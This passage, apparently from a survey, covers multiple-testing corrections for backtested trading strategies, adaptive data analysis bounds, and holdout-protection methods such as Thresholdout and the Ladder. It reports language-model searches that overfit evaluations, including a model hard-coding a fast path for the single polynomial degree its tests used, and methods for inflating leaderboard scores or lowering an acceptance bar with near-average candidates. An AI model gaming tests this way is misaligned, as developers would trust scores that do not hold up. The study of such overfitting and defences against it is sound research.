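Bad candidates therefore distort most of these methods, but in different directions. They raise the threshold for the deflated Sharpe ratio and make White's test less able to detect a good candidate, but they lower the estimated probability of overfitting. Hansen's version of White's test is the least affected.

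### How high the hurdle should be

All four methods count the trials of one search, but thousands of researchers study the same stock prices. Harvey, Liu and Zhu, in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (2016), listed 316 factors, which are variables that supposedly explain why some stocks earn more than others. Most of the original studies accepted a factor if its t-ratio, the estimate divided by its standard error, was above 2. A worthless factor passes that test about 5% of the time. Harvey, Liu and Zhu argued that a new factor should need a t-ratio above 3, and that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false.

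The Bonferroni correction, the simplest for multiple tests, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. For 316 tests, it requires a t-ratio of about 3.8. The real number of tests is larger, since researchers seldom publish the factors that failed.

Harvey and Liu apply this reasoning to single strategies in *Backtesting* (2015). They convert a Sharpe ratio into a t-ratio (roughly the annualized Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years), adjust its p-value for the number of tests, and convert the result back into a lower Sharpe ratio. With ten years of data and 100 trials, the Bonferroni adjustment reduces a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 to about 0.45, a 55% cut, and one of 1.5 to about 1.17, a 22% cut. The common rule of halving every backtested Sharpe ratio therefore cuts the best strategies too much and the weak ones too little.

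Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen judge published factors more favourably in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023). They studied 153 factors and found that most replicate and also work in data from 93 countries. In their view, the large number of factors makes the evidence stronger. They group factors into 13 themes and estimate them jointly, so that a factor gains support when similar factors also have positive returns. The shrinkage formula works the same way, since a high average among the candidates raises the estimate for each. A Bonferroni correction ignores that information and sets a stricter threshold for every factor each time another is added.

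The two sides disagree mainly about whether the published factors are a fair sample of those that researchers tried. If journals print only the successes, the average published result is inflated. The international data weaken this objection, because most of the original studies used American stocks, but nobody has a list of the factors that failed.

### A complete record of an AI search

An AI search can keep such a list automatically. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) built a system in which a language model assembles trading strategies from an approved set of features and rules but can't run its own code. The same function evaluates every valid strategy and adds its score to a ledger, so the trial count doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty.

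In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for large American stocks, using data from 2017 to 2021. The ledger recorded 102 trials. The best strategy bet against recent price moves and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks. The strategy's ratio exceeded the threshold of 1.21, but its deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, below the required 0.95. On data from 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18, compared with 0.60 for holding the stocks.

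A Bonferroni correction would have accepted this strategy. A ratio of 1.69 over five years is 3.8 standard errors above zero, and the best of 102 independent worthless strategies would reach that ratio less than 1% of the time. The stricter test gave the better result here. The same calculation suggests that luck among independent draws doesn't fully explain the failure. The model may have gained from seeing earlier scores, or the market may have changed.

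The probability of overfitting was only 1%, even though the winner lost nearly all of its edge. It stayed above the median because most of the other candidates lost money. Gençay also included every trial in the table, whereas Bailey and colleagues would include only the end result of a guided search.

In a second search, which used Claude Sonnet 5, the best strategy had a ratio of 0.44, which fell to −0.33 on the later data. Gençay then repeated the GPT-4.1 search five times with 18 trials each. All five winners made money in 2022–2025, with ratios between 0.59 and 0.70, about the same as holding the market. None had a deflated ratio above 0.29. Rejecting them may be a mistake, since a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of data for its estimated ratio to be two standard errors above zero.

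No strategy that a model discovered passed in any of the experiments. The method did certify two passive portfolios in a test on 39 exchange-traded funds with nine years of later data. In the same test, a portfolio with random weights earned 23% over those nine years, so a profit on new data can mean little.

The deflated ratio makes sense only for a strategy that the search selected. An American index fund scored 0.97 when Gençay evaluated it in a small set of strategies and 0.31 when he used the 102-trial ledger, although its returns were the same and nobody had found it by searching. The lower score corrects for trials that played no part in choosing the fund.

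Gençay also planted a strategy that used the next day's return, which no trader could know. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 on the earlier data and 51.5 on the later data. Its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, and it also passed the test for overfitting. No realistic number of trials would have changed the verdict. If the trials' Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold would reach 34.7 only after more than $10^{1000}$ trials. New data from the same source would not have exposed the strategy either, because they would contain the same leak. The system guards against leakage by preventing the model from selecting such a feature.

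### A bar inside the search

That study applied the correction after the search had ended, whereas Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, applied it during the search. The search recalculates a Sharpe ratio threshold after every trial and accepts a new candidate only if its Sharpe ratio beats both the threshold and the current best. At the end, it checks the winner against the final threshold and reports "no certifiable discovery" if the winner fails.

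Gençay ran 53 searches of up to 100 candidates each, using the same two language models. All 16 searches without a bar reported a strategy, while 36 of the 37 with a bar reported no certifiable discovery. On later data, the 95% confidence interval for every selected strategy contained zero, including that of the one strategy that passed the bar, whose ratio was 0.58. The bar stopped the system from recommending weak strategies but did not lead the models to better ones.

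It also saved money. In one version, the search stopped once the bar had stayed at or above the best score for three trials in a row. These searches ended after 8 or 9 trials and cost about $0.10 each, compared with $1.80 for a full search.

The 36 rejections are weaker evidence than they appear. Many of the searches used the same stock data, so the 37 tests weren't independent. None of the data contained a planted strategy that worked, so we can't tell how often the bar would reject a good one. The typical interval extended about 0.9 on either side of the estimate, so the tests could have missed a moderate edge.

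The bar was also high for these particular searches, because the models mostly produced variations on a few ideas. Gençay estimates that 100 trials contained only 6 to 8 independent streams of returns. The luckiest of seven independent scores is on average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, while the bar is the estimated average for the luckiest of 100, which is 2.53. If all 100 candidates had been independent and worthless, the best would have beaten the bar about 43% of the time, because the bar doesn't include the extra margin that a deflated ratio of 0.95 requires.

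### How an average candidate lowers the bar

Once the bar $B = \sqrt{V}\,K(N)$ is part of the search, the search can influence it. A new trial always increases $K(N)$, but it can also reduce the measured spread $V$ enough to lower the bar.

Suppose the ledger holds $N$ trials and the next candidate's score lies $d$ standard deviations from their average. The sum of squared deviations was $(N-1)V$. The new trial adds about $d^2V$ to it, and the divisor rises from $N-1$ to $N$, so the new variance is

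$$V' \approx \frac{(N-1)V + d^2V}{N} = V\Big(1+\frac{d^2-1}{N}\Big).$$

Taking the square root halves the relative change, to $(d^2-1)/2N$. For the other factor, use the approximation $K(N)\approx\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Differentiating its logarithm shows that one more trial raises it by a fraction $1/(2N\ln N)$. Adding the two changes gives

$$\Delta \ln B \;\approx\; \frac{1}{2N}\Big(d^2 - 1 + \frac{1}{\ln N}\Big).$$

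For a candidate exactly at the average, $d=0$ and the result is negative whenever $N$ is greater than $e$, or about 2.72. Gençay proves this case. The general formula shows that after 100 trials, any candidate within about 0.9 standard deviations of the average lowers the bar. In an ordinary search $d^2$ averages about 1, so the bar slowly rises, but a search that keeps submitting near-average candidates can lower it.

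In the earlier example, 100 trials with a spread of 0.5 gave a bar of 1.27. Adding thirty candidates with average scores would reduce the spread to 0.44 and the bar to 1.15. The same strategy, with a score of 1.2, would fail the first bar and pass the second.

Gençay proposes two defences. The first is a variance floor, a minimum value for $V$ chosen before the search begins. Gençay set it at 0.12 based on earlier searches, which keeps the bar after 100 trials from dropping below 0.88. The second is to use the highest value the bar has reached so far, so that it can never fall. This removes any benefit from padding the ledger, but one group of candidates with unusually scattered scores raises the bar permanently. Once a search has found a promising strategy, testing bold ideas therefore carries some risk, since a very good or very bad score could push the bar above that strategy's score.

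To test the defences, Gençay inserted 30 near-average candidates into the records of 12 real searches. The ordinary bar fell by a median of 0.18 and the bar with a floor by 0.05, while the bar designed never to fall did not fall in any search.

The evidence that language models exploit the weakness by themselves is slight. When GPT-4.1 could see an ordinary bar, 69% of its candidates were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it saw only the usual performance figures. The share was 64% with a bar that couldn't fall. Each figure comes from three searches, too few to rule out chance.

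Replacing the trial count with the effective number of trials inside the loop would make the problem worse. Near-copies would reduce both the spread and the effective number, so both factors of the bar would fall. Gençay therefore uses the full count during the search and reports the effective number afterwards.

### Whether informed proposals deserve a lower bar

Kvasiuk and colleagues argue that a language model's proposals are not random draws. If they are right, a correction based on the raw trial count may be too harsh. Their Bitcoin searches allow a rough test, because the researchers report Sharpe ratios for both the 2024 data and the held-back 2025 data. The original strategy had a ratio of 4.81 in 2024 and 3.82 in 2025.

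| Part of the system that evolved | Gain in Sharpe ratio, 2024 | Gain in Sharpe ratio, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Target position | +0.02 | +0.62 |
| Order placement | +1.69 | +1.29 |
| Target position and order placement | +1.70 | +1.29 |
| Both of these and the forecast's inputs | +4.04 | +1.83 |

If none of roughly 1,000 independent variants is truly better than the original, the best of them should still gain about 3.2 points by luck on a single year of data. The first three searches gained much less, so a correction based on the raw number of variants would attribute their gains entirely to luck. But the strategies they found also beat the original in 2025, and the two that had gained 1.7 points kept about three-quarters of that improvement, so on this evidence the correction is too strong.

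The reason may be the overlap between the variants rather than the model's knowledge of economics. All the variants traded Bitcoin, and in the first three searches they used the same forecasts, so they shared most of their good and bad luck. A search that made small random edits to the same program would have had the same overlap and justified the same discount. The fourth search had the most freedom because it could also change the forecasts. It had the largest gain in 2024 and lost more than half of it in 2025.

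The 2025 results are also limited, because they cover about nine months and all four searches were tested on the same months. In addition, the same simulator was used for both years, and it assumes that an order fills completely once the price reaches the order's limit. A strategy that exploited this assumption would do well in both years and fail on a real exchange.

Another search by the same team shows that knowledge does not guarantee a better strategy. The team had Claude Code, a programming agent, propose 200 changes to the same trading strategy. The best version earned seven times the original's profit on both sets of data. But its Sharpe ratio in 2025 was 3.54, below the original's 3.82, so risk rose proportionally more than profit.

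Informed proposals raise $\mu$ in the shrinkage formula, the average true quality of the candidates, and a higher $\mu$ justifies a higher estimate for the winner. They don't reduce the noise in each score. We can use the ledger to check whether the proposals were good, because selection affects the average score of all the candidates much less than it affects the best score. In Gençay's main search, most candidates lost money, even though the system gave the model hints from a rotating list of twenty economic ideas.

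A model's knowledge may also come from the test period. If it learned from articles about which strategies worked in 2024, other people's trials on the 2024 data have influenced its proposals, and a count of the trials in its own search won't include them.

A searcher with good ideas can avoid most of the penalty by testing fewer of them. For a single strategy fixed in advance, the bar is zero, and the deflated Sharpe ratio reduces to the ordinary test of one strategy. Such a strategy can still fail. Gençay evaluated his own gold trading system as a single strategy fixed in advance. It had earned 34% between 2007 and 2016, but it lost 13% between 2017 and 2025 while the price of gold soared.

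Zhang (2026), in *Hard to Fool*, limits both the number of trials and the use of the data. A language model proposes trading rules in a fixed format, and the system rejects copies and near-copies before they count as trials, so a budget of 50 trials covers 50 different ideas. At most three rules advance to a second period of data. A final period can be used only once, and the system records its use before anyone sees the result.

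One rule for trading options on the Nasdaq-100 fund QQQ had a Sharpe ratio of 2.94 in the first period and 3.34 in the second. The ratio fell to 0.26 in the final period, and Zhang rejected the rule. The model had produced it in its thirteenth run, so counting only that run's trials would have understated the search. The last two periods each covered about six months, which gives a Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 1.4. The final test was free of selection but too short to measure the rule's true quality with any precision.

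## What a search gains by reacting to its scores

The corrections from finance treat the winner as the luckiest of the candidates that a search tried. But a search that reacts to its scores can also combine the lucky parts of many candidates into a new one. Each part fits the past data slightly better by chance, and together they can score far above the luckiest of the earlier candidates.

### A majority vote among random lists

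*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple way to do this in a prediction contest where teams submit lists of answers. Suppose the 1,000 past events are coin flips, so every predictor has a true accuracy of 50%. A slightly stronger version of the paper's method has three steps.

1. Write 1,000 lists of random yes/no answers to the 1,000 events, and score each list.
2. Reverse every answer in any list that scored below half, so that a score of 48% becomes 52%.
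3. For each event, take the answer that most of the lists now give, and submit the result as one more candidate.

To find the final score, let $n$ be the number of events and $k$ the number of lists. For one list, let $D$ be the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. It has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt n$, and for a normal distribution the average distance from zero is

$$\mathbb{E}|D| \approx \sqrt{2n/\pi},$$

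or about 25 answers here. After the reversals, the average list has 25 more right answers than wrong ones, which makes it 51.3% accurate on the past events.

Now take a single event. Its $k$ votes are independent, and each is right 51.3% of the time. The number of right votes minus wrong votes therefore has a mean of $k\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, about 25, and a standard deviation of about $\sqrt k$, or 32. The majority is right when this difference is positive, so

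$$\text{measured accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{k\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}}{\sqrt{k}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right) = \Phi(0.80) \approx 79\%.$$

The best single list scores only about 55%. On new coin flips, both are right half the time.

| Random lists scored | Best single list | Majority vote | True accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
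| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 99% | 50% |

The majority vote would easily pass a correction based on the trial count. The search made 1,001 trials, and the best of that many independent random lists should score about 3.2 standard errors above 50%. The vote scores 18 standard errors above 50%. It would take more than $10^{75}$ independent random lists to produce a winner that good, so the effective number of trials is far larger than the actual number.

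Blum and Hardt's own version discards the lists that score below half. That leaves about 500 votes, and the same formula gives 71%. They tested it on a simulated contest with 12,000 hidden answers, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The public score kept improving, while the final list remained no better than chance on the other 8,000. Rounding the scores slightly does not stop the method. Blum and Hardt prove that it still works when each reported score is off by as much as $1/\sqrt n$, about 3 percentage points for 1,000 events.

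### How much data adaptive questions need

Theorists study this problem in a more general form. An analyst asks questions about a population of events, and a mechanism answers them using a sample of $n$ events. Each question assigns every possible event a number between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is the average of those numbers over the whole population. For example, the question "How accurate is this predictor?" assigns 1 to each event the predictor gets right and 0 to the rest. In a backtest, the search is the analyst and the scoring program is the mechanism. The scoring program in an ordinary backtest answers with the raw average over its sample.

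Suppose all $k$ answers must be within $\alpha$ of the truth. If the analyst fixes the questions in advance, the union bound shows that raw averages need data of order $\log k/\alpha^2$. The majority vote shows that adaptive questions need far more. When $k$ is much smaller than $n$, its inflation is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}},$$

so keeping the inflation below $\alpha$ takes at least $k/(\pi^2\alpha^2)$ events. With 1,000 lists and a tolerance of 5 points, that is about 40,500 events. For 1,000 candidates fixed in advance, about 2,100 events are enough for a 95% guarantee. With a million candidates, the figures are 40 million and 3,500.

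Drawing fresh events for every question also takes on the order of $k/\alpha^2$ events, up to a logarithmic factor. So in the worst case, reusing one sample and answering with raw averages saves almost no data.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, point out that a single round of adaptivity is enough to do this damage. In the majority vote, for example, the search writes the first 1,000 lists before it sees any score, and only the last candidate depends on the results. If a developer scores each batch of candidates on a fresh slice of data, $r$ batches need data of order $r\log k/\alpha^2$. This is useful only if the developer knows $r$. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) develops a way to bound the number of rounds by examining an analysis program before it runs.

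A counting argument explains why the trial count is the wrong number to use. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues observe in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that if $b$ bits describe all the earlier results, there are at most $2^b$ possible sets of results. Each set leads to one next candidate, so the union bound has to cover every candidate the search might have scored, including those it never reached. The majority vote uses one bit from each of 1,000 scores, which records whether the list beat 50%. There are therefore $2^{1000}$ possible sets of results, as many as there are answer lists, so the guarantee for 1,000 events is worthless. The same argument shows that data of order $k$, times a logarithmic factor, is enough for raw averages.

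Adding carefully chosen noise to the answers reduces the requirement from order $k$ to order $\sqrt k$. The newest result, in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026), also improves the dependence on $\alpha$, and the result has been verified with the proof assistant Lean.

| Questions and answers | Order of data needed | Example: a million questions, $\alpha$ = 0.05 |
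|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions, raw averages | $\log k/\alpha^2$ | 5,500 |
| Adaptive questions, raw averages | $k/\alpha^2$ | 400 million |
| Adaptive questions, earlier noisy mechanisms | $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$ | 400,000 |
| Adaptive questions, Gribelyuk and colleagues | $\sqrt k/\alpha + 1/\alpha^2$ | 20,400 |

The examples leave out constant factors, and the last three rows also leave out logarithmic ones, so they show how the laws compare rather than how much data a developer should collect.

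Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, cite an earlier proof that keeping answers close to both the truth and the sample averages requires data of order at least $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$. A mechanism that needs less data must therefore sometimes give an answer that clearly disagrees with its own backtest.

### Why the limit is about n² questions

The square-root law implies that a sample of $n$ events can support about $n^2$ adaptive questions at a fixed tolerance. A rough calculation shows where the square comes from.

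Suppose the mechanism answers with the raw average plus random noise, and the analyst wants to find out which events are in the sample. Each question assigns +1 or −1 at random to every possible event, so the analyst knows the correct answer is close to 0. For each event, the analyst multiplies the event's value in each question by the mechanism's answer to that question and adds up the products.

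An event in the sample supplies $1/n$ of every raw average, so after $k$ questions its total is about $k/n$. For an event outside the sample the total is pure chance, with a typical size of $e\sqrt k$, where $e$ is the typical error in an answer. The sampled events stand out once

$$\frac{k}{n} > e\sqrt{k}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k > e^2n^2.$$

Without added noise, $e$ is about $1/\sqrt n$, and the analyst succeeds after about $n$ questions. Noise makes the analyst's task harder, but it can't exceed the error $\alpha$ the mechanism is allowed. The analyst therefore needs at most about $\alpha^2n^2$ questions.

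Once the analyst knows the sample, they can defeat the mechanism with one more question, which assigns 1 to the sampled events and 0 to all others. The sample average is then 1, while the correct answer is close to 0. The equivalent in a backtest is a candidate world model that is right about the recorded events and wrong about nearly everything else.

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) extended this kind of attack to every mechanism with limited computing power. It uses fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers invented to trace pirated films. A studio puts a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy, so that a blend of several copies still identifies at least one of the customers who made it. In the attack, the sampled events correspond to those customers and the mechanism's answers correspond to the blend. The analyst identifies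 one event, excludes it from later questions and repeats the process. Each event takes about $n^2$ questions, so recovering nearly the whole sample takes about $n^3$.

*Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) reduced the total to order $n^2$ with a code that adapts as it identifies each event. This matches what the noisy mechanisms achieve, apart from logarithmic factors.

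Both proofs make these assumptions:

- The analyst needs only moderate computing power, meaning time polynomial in the size of the problem. It knows the distribution of events, but not which events are in the sample.
- The mechanism also has to work in polynomial time.
- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, and much of modern encryption depends on them.
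- The number of possible events grows faster than any polynomial in $n$. Otherwise the sample could eventually represent the whole population.

The encryption prevents the mechanism from getting information about the population from the question. Each event comes with a secret key, and the analyst uses that key to encrypt the question's value for the event. The mechanism has keys only for the $n$ events in its sample, so it can't decrypt the other values without breaking the encryption. Unlimited computing power would make that possible, but Steinke and Ullman prove that even unlimited power doesn't help if the events have enough attributes, on the order of $n^2$.

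When events have fewer attributes, a mechanism with unlimited computing power can answer exponentially many questions. Dwork and colleagues' method for this takes time proportional to the number of possible events, which is far too long when events have a few hundred yes/no attributes.

An ordinary backtest is easier to defeat. Hardt and Ullman call a mechanism "natural" if its answer depends only on the question's values for the sampled events. A program that scores predictors by whether they were right about past events meets this definition, even if it adds noise or processes the results in a complicated way. The attack on natural mechanisms needs no encryption or assumption about one-way functions, and it works however much computing power the mechanism has.

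A common objection to these attacks is that an analyst who already knows the distribution has no reason to ask about it. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia, 2023) therefore separates the party that chooses the distribution from the analyst, who starts with no more information about it than the mechanism has. Computationally limited mechanisms still fail after about $n^2$ questions, but the proof needs the stronger assumption that public-key cryptography is possible. The paper also shows that attacks built like the known ones cannot work in this setting against a mechanism with unlimited computing power. It remains open whether such a mechanism could answer many more questions from an uninformed analyst.

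In *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) prove that a mechanism without randomness can do much worse, because an analyst with unlimited computing power can defeat any such mechanism after about $n\log n$ questions. In the simplest version of the attack, the analyst lists every sample consistent with the answers so far, simulates the mechanism on each, and picks a question whose answer will rule out a constant fraction of them. Against an analyst with ordinary computing power, a mechanism without randomness can still answer about $n^2$ questions by deriving random-looking noise from its own data, assuming that secure pseudorandom generators exist. The attack therefore matters little for searches that run on real computers.

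### What an ordinary AI search has in common with the worst case

The $n^2$ limit means that nobody can guarantee accurate answers to more questions than that without assuming something about the search or the data. The lower bounds behind it rely on an analyst that sets out to expose the sample. An AI search that only seeks a better predictor has no reason to encrypt its questions or trace individual events, so the limit doesn't predict when a real search will overfit.

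The majority vote needs much less. The search only has to react to scores, combine candidates that did well, and change its answers for some events without changing the rest. Ordinary model development does all of this. Suppose a developer sorts the 1,000 coin flips into 100 groups of ten, perhaps by region and month, and starts with random predictions. For each group, an AI agent then tries an exception to the current rule that reverses the group's predictions, and keeps it if the score rises.

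In a group of ten coin flips, the better of the two options is right 6.23 times on average. After 100 trials, the predictor therefore scores 62.3% on the past events, but it is still right only half the time on new ones. The best of 100 independent random lists would score 54%. The average trial raises the score by only 0.12 percentage points, so no single step would look suspicious, and every exception might come with a plausible explanation. With one event per group, 1,000 trials would bring the score to 100%.

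Statisticians have known a version of this problem, called Freedman's paradox, since the 1980s. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* describes an analyst who keeps the variables that appear related to an outcome and then fits a regression to them on the same data. The fitted relationships look statistically significant even when no real ones exist. Like the majority vote, this procedure selects many weak accidental patterns and adds them together.

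*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) proves that a search can inflate its score in this way even if it learns only which of two candidates scored higher. With $k$ such comparisons on $n$ test cases, the inflation can be of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, the same rate as for the majority vote. The main assumption is that candidates can recognise features of individual test cases and treat those cases differently.

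Programs written by language models do this even when nobody tells the models to cheat. Gallego had three models repeatedly revise programs for graphics processors, keeping each revision that ran faster on the test settings. For 16 of the 53 final programs that beat the starting version, the improvement did not carry over to a new setting, although two of those failures were harmless because the hardware was already near its limit. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote special fast code for the one polynomial degree that the tests used. The program became 8.1 times as fast on the tests, but with a different degree it ran at 0.9 times the speed of the original.

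These searches lasted only 10 to 15 rounds, and the models received separate results for each of a handful of test settings. Separate results are much more informative than one overall score on 1,000 events, so the failure rate may not apply to backtests. The experiment still shows that capable models write the kind of candidates the theory assumes.

The majority vote also works with realistic predictors. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) built thousands of random routers, each sending some test questions to one language model and the rest to another. They used a majority vote to combine the routers that did well, then compared the result with existing models on four benchmarks. When the attacker could see the task-by-task scores of every router that no earlier submission had beaten across the board, the final router came first on the reused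 questions in 88% to 100% of trials, but never on held-out questions. This was a deliberate attack with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development has a similar effect.

Real searches also differ from the worst case in ways that limit the damage. An AI agent's candidates often share most of their errors, so combining them adds less than combining random lists. A search that keeps only its current best candidate ignores most of the information in the other scores, while the majority vote uses all of it. An agent may also reject an exception that makes no sense, even if it raises the score. However, these behaviors depend on the particular search, and more freedom or more pressure to improve the score could change them.

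Restricting the candidates themselves is more dependable. If the search can choose only from a list that the developer fixed before looking at the data, the union bound covers every candidate on the list, in whatever order the search tries them. For a model with a million possible combinations of settings, the limit on 1,000 events is still 9.4 points, even if an agent studies every score before choosing the next combination. An agent that can write any program has no such list, so it can add an exception for any group of past events. The 100 exceptions in the coin-flip example would fit in 100 bits.

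## Tests that reveal less to the search

A developer can limit what an agent learns about the test, even if the agent writes its own programs and so can't be given a fixed list of candidates. The agent's candidates depend on the test events only through the replies it receives. If only a few replies are possible, the agent can arrive at only a few candidates, and the union bound covers all of them.

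### The description-length bound

Suppose that everything a search learns about the test amounts to one of $M$ messages, and that the developer fixed the set of possible messages before using the test. A message might be the whole sequence of "accept" and "reject" replies in one search. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state the guarantee that follows from the counting argument of the previous section. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final candidate satisfies

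$$|\hat R_n(\hat h) - R(\hat h)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

To prove this, we fix the training data and the search's random seeds, then imagine running the search $M$ times, each time giving it a different message regardless of what the test would have replied. Each run produces one candidate, giving a list $h_1$ to $h_M$. The test events did not influence this list, so the earlier guarantee for a fixed list of candidates applies, with $M$ in place of $N$. The real search receives one of the $M$ messages, so its candidate is on the list.

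A message of $b$ bits has $2^b$ possible values, so each bit adds 0.69 to the logarithm. With 1,000 events, a tolerance of 10 points and $\delta$ = 5%, the search can receive at most 23 bits. One raw score can take 1,001 values, which is almost 10 bits, so three raw scores exceed the limit.

The coin-flip search that kept or rejected 100 exceptions received 100 bits, which limits the inflation to 19 points for 1,000 events. The actual inflation was 12.3 points, so a fairly ordinary search can come close to the worst case for the information it receives.

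The developer can also limit information at the end of the search. In a second method from Bertran and colleagues, an agent searches freely and then writes a short description of its best candidate. Another agent, without access to the test, rebuilds the candidate from the description and the training data. If the description has at most 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the bound for 5,000 test events is about 20 points. This bound is very loose because it gives meaningless strings of tokens the same weight as sensible descriptions. It also applies only to the rebuilt candidate.

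### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues developed Thresholdout, which reports a holdout score only when it differs clearly from the training score. The developer chooses a threshold $T$, a noise scale $\nu$ and a budget $B$. The program adds random noise to the threshold before it handles the candidates.

1. If the budget has reached zero, return nothing.
2. Compute the candidate's average score on the training data and on the holdout.
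3. Add fresh noise to the threshold, and compare the result with the gap between the two averages.
4. If the gap is smaller, return the training score.
5. If the gap is larger, return the holdout score plus noise, subtract one from the budget, and draw new noise for the threshold.

The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and has tails that fall off exponentially. Its scale is $2\nu$ for the threshold, $4\nu$ for each comparison and $\nu$ for each reported score.

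With a threshold of 4 points, a candidate that scores 74% on the training data and 72% on the holdout will usually get the reply "74%". The search could have computed that number itself, so the reply reveals only that the two scores are close. A candidate that scores 74% and 60% will get a reply near 60%, which uses up one unit of the budget.

The noise is there to make the replies differentially private, a property that computer scientists first defined to protect people whose records are in a database. Let $S$ and $S'$ be two datasets that differ in a single event. A randomized procedure $A$ is $\lambda$-differentially private if, for every set of outcomes $O$,

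$$\Pr[A(S)\in O] \;\le\; e^{\lambda}\,\Pr[A(S')\in O].$$

For $\lambda$ = 0.05, replacing one event changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 5%.

A short argument shows why this limits overfitting. Let $h$ be the candidate that the search chooses using the holdout $S$, and let $h'$ be the one it would choose if a fresh event replaced event $i$. Privacy implies that $h$ is right about event $i$ at most $e^\lambda$ times as often as $h'$ is. But $h'$ has never had any contact with event $i$, so its chance of being right about it is simply its true accuracy, which on average equals that of $h$. Therefore

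$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R_n(h)] \;\le\; e^{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[R(h)].$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.05 and true accuracy is 70%, expected inflation is at most 3.6 points. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues prove the stronger result that the chance of the holdout score being off by more than $\lambda$ is at most $6e^{-\lambda^2 n}$.

The developer doesn't need to know how the search works. Anything a search computes from private replies is also private, including all its later candidates. However, privacy weakens as the number of noisy scores grows, and for this reason Thresholdout has a budget. Replies that only confirm the training score cost almost nothing. To keep $k$ answers within $\alpha$ of the truth with probability $1-\delta$, the holdout needs on the order of

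$$\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{\alpha^2}\,\sqrt{B}$$

events, leaving out a further logarithmic factor. The number of candidates can be exponential in $n$, as long as the number that overfit the training data stays well below $n^2$.

With the constants in the proof, the guarantee requires a lot of data. For 1,000 candidates, a tolerance of 5 points and $\delta$ = 5%, the proof sets the noise scale $\nu$ at 0.000046. One event can change an average by $1/n$, so a noisy score is $1/(n\nu)$-private. Keeping $1/(n\nu)$ below 0.05 for even one score takes about 430,000 events, compared with 2,100 for candidates fixed in advance.

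Dwork and colleagues therefore used looser settings and normally distributed noise in their experiment. They generated 20,000 data points with 10,000 random variables each, gave each point a random yes/no label, and put half the points in the training data and half in the holdout. A simulated analyst picked the variables most correlated with the label in the training data, dropped those whose correlation didn't hold up in the holdout, and combined the rest into a classifier. With 500 variables selected, the classifier scored over 63% on both the training data and the holdout, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data. The analyst had used the holdout to choose the variables, so the holdout could no longer measure the classifier's accuracy.

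When the same analyst used Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 points, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables had a weak but real relationship with the label. An ideal classifier using those 20 would be right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout.

Thresholdout works best when training scores roughly match performance on new data. A large neural network may fit its training events perfectly, so that every candidate scores 100% on them and every query uses up budget. The developer can avoid this by replacing the training scores with scores on a separate development set, which the search can use without limit. As the search overfits that set, however, the gaps between development and holdout scores will grow, and queries will start to use up the budget again.

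The guarantee also requires scores with a limited range, so it doesn't apply to profit. SparseValidate, also from Dwork and colleagues, answers yes/no questions about any quantity, such as "Is this strategy's Sharpe ratio above 1?", and stops after a fixed number of "yes" replies. If it stops after the third "yes", at most two of the replies before the thousandth question can be "yes", which allows about 500,000 possible sequences of earlier replies. To keep the chance of a false "yes" to that question below 5%, the threshold has to be about 5.2 standard errors above zero, compared with 1.6 for a single strategy fixed in advance.

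### The Ladder

A developer who wants only the best candidate doesn't need a score for every candidate. Blum and Hardt's Ladder method publishes only the best score so far. If a new candidate beats that score by more than a chosen step $\eta$, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old one.

Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the published score can rise only about $1/\eta$ times. To record the whole history of a search with $k$ candidates, it is enough to note when each rise happened and what the new score was. This takes roughly $\log_2(k/\eta)/\eta$ bits, so the description-length bound gives an error of order $\sqrt{\log k/(\eta n)}$. Rounding and ignoring small gains add an error of up to about $\eta$. A larger step reduces the error from overfitting but increases the error from rounding. The two are equal when $\eta^3$ is about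 $\log k/n$, and Blum and Hardt prove that the total error is then of order

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

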